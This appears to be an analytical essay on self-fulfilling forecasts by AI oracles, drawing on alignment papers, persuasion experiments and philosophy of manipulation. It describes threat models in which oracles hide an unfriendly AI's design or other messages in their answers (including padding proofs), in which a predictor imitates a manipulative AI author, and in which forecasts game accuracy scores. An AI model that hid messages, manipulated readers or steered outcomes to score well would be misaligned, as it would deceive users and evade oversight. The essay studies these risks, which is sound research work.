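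In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong argues that two reward-seeking counterfactual oracles could create an unfriendly AI directly. Each would hide in its answer the design of an AI that gives the other oracle the maximum reward. A commenter replied that the oracles don't have to seek rewards. Suppose one forecasts share prices and the other forecasts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself, and both publish figures that encode the same AI. In the world without the crop forecast, people still read the share forecast and build the AI, which then manipulates the harvest so that the yields encode its own code. This makes the crop forecast correct, and the share forecast is correct for the same reason.

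This example shows that two such forecasts could be consistent with each other, but not that two oracles would produce them. Oracles that start with ordinary forecasts and gradually adjust to each other are very unlikely to arrive at figures that encode a working AI. The commenter suggested that each oracle should assume that its own program, and every program with the same logical structure, gives no answer. But it would be hard to specify which programs count as having the same structure, especially if another company built them.

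### Predicting text that AI systems write

Language models can run into this problem whenever somebody asks for an impressive document. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of text and asks how it would complete a document whose title promises a full solution to making advanced AI safe. The answer depends on who would most likely have written such a document. The paper compares this to an exceptionally strong game of chess, which most likely came from people in 1990 and almost certainly from a computer in 2022. If the likeliest author is an unfriendly AI that wants to manipulate its readers, an accurate predictor will produce its best guess at what that AI would write. That guess could be dangerous even if the model is less capable than the AI it is predicting.

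Hubinger and colleagues also give an example of a model treating an AI as a possible author. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's later training may have taught the model to describe itself as an AI. When they asked it to name the author at the start of the article instead, it named "Sophia".

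A hypothetical example shows why ambitious requests are riskier. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an unfriendly AI already exists, and that it would certainly produce the document. If it doesn't exist, people produce the document with probability x. If the document appears, the chance that the AI wrote it is, by Bayes' rule, 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99x), which rises as x falls.

| Chance that people would produce the document | Chance that the AI wrote it, if it appears |
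|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to make a human author more likely. A user could describe a world in which AI progress has stalled, for example because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. But an AI that already exists could fake evidence of the disaster, and describing an unlikely world can make it more plausible that an AI did so. Developers could instead train only on text from before capable AI existed, but they would lose newer data. Removing AI-written text from that data might not be enough, since an AI could persuade people to write what it wants.

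A user could also request only what people could plausibly have produced. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this approach stops working for tasks that no group of people could do. They are also doubtful about limiting a model to proofs that a computer can check. Armstrong had similarly said during the contest that he could easily hide a message in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. Another participant suggested asking for the shortest proof, which would leave less room to hide a message.

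The most speculative version doesn't require an unfriendly AI to exist within the forecast's range. A distant or future AI could run many simulations of the oracle. If the oracle assigns a high probability to its data coming from one of these simulations, it may predict whatever data the simulator would give it next. Changing the question doesn't help, because the simulator can ask the same question. Hubinger and colleagues think an oracle would avoid this if it had a fixed model of the physical process that collects its data, but they don't know how to guarantee that.

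In later work on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues warn that if an imagined world contradicts the training data, any probability could seem valid. Their guardrail might still catch a hostile message, because it assesses an answer's likely effects, not who wrote it. But it would have to detect the danger in a message whose author might be far more capable than the guardrail.

### When the message makes itself true

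A message from an unfriendly AI can be dangerous without being self-fulfilling. The readers of a counterfactual oracle can't affect whether its prediction is correct. Suppose the AI was certain to arise in the silent week, and readers build it and it writes the same message at the end of their own week. The prediction is then self-confirming, but it would have been correct even if nobody had read it, as the forecast of Halley's comet would have been.

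If the AI had only a 1% chance of arising, its message could be self-fulfilling. The oracle might draw the message in a week when the AI would not otherwise have arisen, and people might then build the AI because they read the message. The share and crop forecasts are self-fulfilling as a pair, since neither would have come true if nobody had read them.

Some text is dangerous without making any prediction come true. In a 2020 discussion about asking a language model for posts on AI safety, one participant imagined two harmful posts, neither of which would need a hostile author. The first explains in detail how an unfriendly AI could take over the world, and terrorists who read it realise that they can carry out the plan without an AI. The second, about the theory of fun, describes a card game so enjoyable that researchers neglect their work.

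Writing about AI can also come true because other AI systems read it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that discussions of AI in a model's training data can cause the model to behave well or badly in the ways they describe. An oracle's published writing about AI could influence later models in this way if developers train them on it.

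## How does this differ from ordinary persuasion?

An analyst who owns a share and an oracle scored on accuracy might both say that the share will rise, and either statement might lead the same people to buy it. If the two are dangerous in the same way, existing protections against salesmen and propagandists should also work against oracles.

### What counts as manipulation?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. Philosophers have described manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of force. None of these fits every familiar case. A teenager who nags for a phone isn't tricking anybody, and Shakespeare's Iago deceives Othello without pressuring him.

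As a working definition, persuasion means trying to change what someone believes or does. It becomes manipulation when it works through trickery or pressure instead of good reasons.

By this definition, a self-fulfilling prediction can do great harm without manipulating all the people who act on it. Once the other depositors at Merton's bank have heard the rumour, anyone who joins the queue has a true belief and a good reason to withdraw. The philosopher Joel Rudinow described a similar case in which a man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. A depositor who knows that the rumour began as a lie is in the psychiatrist's position, because he isn't fooled but still has to withdraw his money.

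Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires an intention. Some hold that the manipulator must intend to lead the other person astray. Marcia Baron argues that recklessness is enough, as when someone wants a particular result and doesn't care how they get it. Michael Klenk's account requires only that the influencer disregard whether the method shows people any reason to do what the influencer wants.

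The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this debate to an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps whichever leads to the most purchases. The algorithm may end up with tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One response is that manipulation needs no intention, and another is that an algorithm can manipulate only in a looser sense. We could also blame designers who took too little care over what their algorithm might do.

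An oracle that compares answers by their expected scores is similar to a system designed to increase a particular behaviour, except that its designers asked only for accuracy. Blaming careless designers seems to fit this case best, since they could have worked out that the score rewards influence. That blame doesn't fit an oracle that reports its honest estimate and happens to start a bank run.

### Five differences

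The table compares a persuader who wants a particular result with an oracle that picks self-fulfilling answers because they score well.

| | Persuader | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What does the speaker gain? | The result, such as a sale or a vote | A better score, whatever the result |
| Must the claim turn out true? | No, people only have to believe it for long enough | Yes, or nearly true |
| Who picks the direction? | The speaker, to suit the speaker's interests | Nobody in particular, since the score favours whatever is easiest to predict |
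| Does a record of accuracy expose it? | Often, if the speaker exaggerates | No, the record gets better |
| Which safeguards work? | Disclosing interests, checking facts, getting a second opinion | Grading only answers that nobody reads, or comparing outcomes with and without the forecast |

People can correct for a persuader's bias when they know its direction. A buyer who knows that an analyst owns the share can discount the analyst's enthusiasm. Heitzig's founder has no such bias to correct for, because extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about her startup get the same quadratic score.

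A second opinion is also less useful to her, because once her investors have read the answer 0.1, an honest second oracle can confirm it. Its answer would be more useful if it had been given before anyone read the first one's answer. Levmore similarly concludes that the way to test human forecasters' skill is to have them make predictions that nobody announces.

### How far can a speaker steer without being wrong?

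A careful persuader doesn't have to exaggerate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible but must report everything an investigation finds. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict the 30 guilty defendants after a thorough one.

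The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it. She reaches the right verdict in 70 of the 100 cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

The judge has to know how the prosecutor chose the investigation. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show that a track record can replace this knowledge. Their expert knows the true probability of an event each day and announces a forecast. The client knows nothing else and applies a calibration test, checking, for example, that the event happened on about 60% of the days when the expert said 60%. If the penalty for failing is large enough, the expert's best strategy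 is to pass the test while steering the client as effectively as if the client knew the expert's method.

Suppose an analyst earns a commission each time a client buys a share for the day. The share has an 80% chance of rising on half of all days and a 20% chance on the other half, and only the analyst knows which days are which. The client makes $2 if the share rises and loses $3 if it falls, so buying breaks even at a 60% chance, and the client buys whenever the forecast is at least that high. Over 100 days, the analyst can announce the true chances, or can group 25 of the bad days with the 50 good ones and announce 60% for all 75. On average, the share then rises on 40 of the good days and 5 of the bad ones, which is 60% of the 75 days.

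| Over 100 typical days | Honest forecasts | Blended forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a forecast of 80% | 50 | 0 |
| Days with a forecast of 60% | 0 | 75 |
| Days with a forecast of 20% | 50 | 25 |
| Days on which the client buys | 50 | 75 |
| Client's total profit | $50 | $0 |

The analyst earns 50% more commissions, and the client loses the whole benefit of the advice. Both sets of forecasts pass the calibration test. Looking back, the client can't find an obviously better policy either, because never buying would also have made nothing and always buying would have lost $50. Jain and Perchet prove the general result that, in the long run, someone who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well as they would with any single fixed action.

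This kind of steering is limited because the analyst can hide information but can't make the share rise more often. In the long run, only honest forecasts or blends of them pass the test, and blending doesn't change the average. In the example, both sets of forecasts average 50%, which is how often the share rises.

This limit doesn't apply to a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 10% on average, and nothing a newspaper prints can affect it. A newspaper with a perfect calibration record could then announce a 90% chance at most one time in nine, and it could reach that rate only if it knew in advance that there would be no run the other eight times. But if depositors respond as they do in the example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of 90% makes the chance of a run 90%, so the newspaper could announce 90% every time and remain perfectly calibrated.

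A client could check the quadratic score as well as calibration. The average loss under this score is 0.16 for the honest analyst and 0.22 for the blended forecasts, so paying the analyst according to it would remove the incentive to blend. Self-fulfilling forecasts can pass this check too, because the quadratic score improves when an event becomes easier to predict.

### Four cases

An analyst who owns the share being forecast is a persuader, but the forecast may also fulfil itself. Levmore gives the example of Warren Buffett, an investor famous for his long record of success, buying a company's shares at $30. His own purchases might push the price up to $33, and other people then buy because he did. If the company's earnings later disappoint, the price falls again and his reputation suffers. Disclosing that Buffett owns the shares is an awkward safeguard, because that news attracts the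 other buyers.

If a client pays the same analyst only for accuracy, using the quadratic score, the analyst has no reason to favour the share or blend forecasts. This works well while few people follow the advice. But if enough people follow it to move the price, the analyst can earn more under the same score by making the market predictable.

A forecaster's influence on a market can make the forecast look wrong. Levmore supposes that Buffett shuns private equity, which is investment in companies that don't trade on a stock exchange. Other investors withdraw their money, so private equity firms can fund only their best prospects. Their rate of return rises, and Buffett looks wrong. An analyst paid according to how forecasts turned out might learn to avoid this type and make more of the type that confirms itself.

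A doctor who gives an honest but discouraging prognosis gains nothing from it and isn't trying to change anyone's choice, so this isn't persuasion under the working definition. The prognosis can still make itself come true if it leads to the withdrawal of treatment, as sometimes seems to happen after a cardiac arrest. The doctor has no interest to disclose and has said nothing a fact-checker could correct.

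The doctor also has to choose a wording. Patients are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die, though both statements are true. Deliberately choosing one can still be manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although some people argue that it can't be because every description pushes the patient one way or the other. The encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

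The same answer applies to an oracle that must choose between 0.1 and 0.9 for the founder's startup. It can't avoid influencing her, but it could still choose for a bad reason. Its choice also matters more than the doctor's choice of words. A patient who hears "90% survive" can work out that 10% die, but the founder can't work out from 0.1 that 0.9 would also have been correct.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

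Researchers have measured how much AI systems can change people's minds when instructed to. In the largest trial, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The average chatbot moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. A 200-word message without any conversation still moved people by about 7 points, and this result is more relevant to an oracle that gives a single written answer.

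Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, but only 62% of the claims one version of GPT-4o made under that instruction were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of making many claims rather than the source of the persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive.

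An oracle's designers might grade only its forecast, which could come true even if the reasons it gave were false. Readers might not notice that the reasons were false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt that it had lied or made things up.

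That project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to a person's message length and writing speed. These limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Limits on length therefore work against this kind of persuasion, but they can do little about a forecast that is only one number.

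The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. A short-lived effect may still be enough for a self-fulfilling forecast, since a depositor only has to believe the bank will fail until they withdraw their money.

Predictions come true through what people do, and people's opinions are a poor guide to their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. In the second, a conversation with an AI system raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information about the issue changed opinions the most, but it was the least effective approach for getting people to sign.

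The effect on behaviour appeared mainly among people who already supported the cause. This suggests a forecast may most strongly influence readers who are already inclined to act, as Bob was when he asked the prediction system about Alice.

In all of these trials, the researchers paid people to hold the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved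 them by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

The effect was small partly because 40% of these users never saw a mention of basic income. That can't be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. The result is reassuring about systems that try to steer people in passing, but less so about oracles. People ask an oracle a question when they want an answer to act on, so it doesn't need to find a chance to raise the subject.

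Disclosure, a standard remedy for persuasion, performed poorly in a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a sponsored product 26.8% of the time when a chatbot only listed sponsored products first. That rose to 55.5% when the chatbot actively promoted them, even though the researchers had warned people about the promotion and labelled the products "Sponsored".

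None of these trials tested a forecast on its own or checked whether a prediction came true because people believed it. They show that AI systems can change opinions and prompt easy actions such as signing a petition, which is a much smaller step than closing a company.

### Is it only persuasion with an unusual motive?

There is a good case that this is ordinary persuasion. An oracle's answer has no effect until somebody believes it and acts on it, and the stories rely on the trust, fear, greed and deference that advertisers and demagogues have long exploited. Merton's bank failed because of a rumour, decades before anyone could have asked a machine about it. Anything that makes readers harder to persuade also limits how far an answer can shift the outcome. The oracles that plead and threaten are manipulative in the ordinary sense. A clean record of accuracy isn't unique to oracles either,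 since the analyst on commission also has one.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further and treats many predictions as a way of exercising power. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), an interview about her book of the same name, she calls most predictions in politics and public life "power plays in disguise". For example, a technology executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything is making a sales pitch in the form of a forecast. People who accept it as fact buy the product, which makes it true. Véliz advises them to treat such predictions as invitations to defy them. On this view, the typical forecaster has a stake in the outcome, like the analyst who owns the share.

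Another of her examples fits the opposite view better. A hiring program rejects an applicant, perhaps because of his unusual CV. Other companies use much the same program or the same data, so they reject him too. The program's makers can then call it accurate, because he never found a job. Nobody needed to persuade him of anything or want him unemployed, and he couldn't get an interview by defying the prediction.

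Véliz proposes that we stop making predictions about individuals when deciding things like who gets a job, but still allow predictions about whole populations. She notes that ancient Rome outlawed predicting a person's death because the person often ended up murdered. Enforcing such a rule doesn't require proof of a lie or a motive. But the rule would also prohibit some helpful predictions, such as those school districts use to find pupils who need extra support.

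Some of her claims are too strong. She says that nobody knows what lies ahead, but forecasting models do measurably better than guesses. According to the University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI*, one of the book's main theses is that predictions about humans tend to be self-fulfilling. But many make themselves less likely to come true, such as predictions of hospital readmission that prompt extra care.

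People who think this danger is distinct from ordinary persuasion can point first to the doctor's prognosis and the hiring program, which do harm without anyone intending it. They can add that the quadratic score rewards self-fulfilling forecasts but penalises the analyst's blended ones.

A persuader who exaggerates risks losing trust, whereas a forecaster whose predictions fulfil themselves gains trust each time. Readers who trust the forecaster more will respond more strongly to the next prediction, which can move the self-confirming forecast further from what would have happened without an announcement. Levmore notes that self-fulfilment is likely to improve a prophet's reputation undeservedly, while a prediction that defeats itself casts doubt on the prophet. People may therefore come to trust most the forecasters whose influence happens to make their predictions come true.

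The argument that self-fulfilling answers are a form of ordinary persuasion is convincing as an account of how they affect readers, and any protection that makes readers more cautious should help against both these answers and other persuasion. The argument is much weaker on detection, because regulators and fact-checkers usually look for a hidden interest, a false statement or a poor record, and a short self-fulfilling forecast may have none of these.

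### Would developers' safety rules notice?

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's framework originally tracked persuasion as a category of risk. The version of April 2025 dropped it and left persuasion to other rules, including restrictions on using its models for political campaigning. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. (Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed since.)

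Rules on AI persuasion mainly address people who misuse a model to influence others, but a self-fulfilling answer can occur without misuse. A typical persuasion test gives a model a position to argue for and measures how far people move towards it. An oracle that answers a founder's question has no assigned position, and she may be right to believe its answer. A rule against dishonesty wouldn't prevent a self-fulfilling answer if the oracle reported its real estimate.

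Existing tests would be more likely to catch an oracle that pleads with its readers or threatens them than one that influences them only through its forecasts. Suppose a model told a thousand founders that each had a one in ten chance of succeeding, and a hundred of them succeeded. An accuracy test would rate the model's calibration as excellent, even if 400 would have succeeded without the forecast. Testers would need a randomised comparison, like the one van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for hospitals, to detect the forecast's effect.
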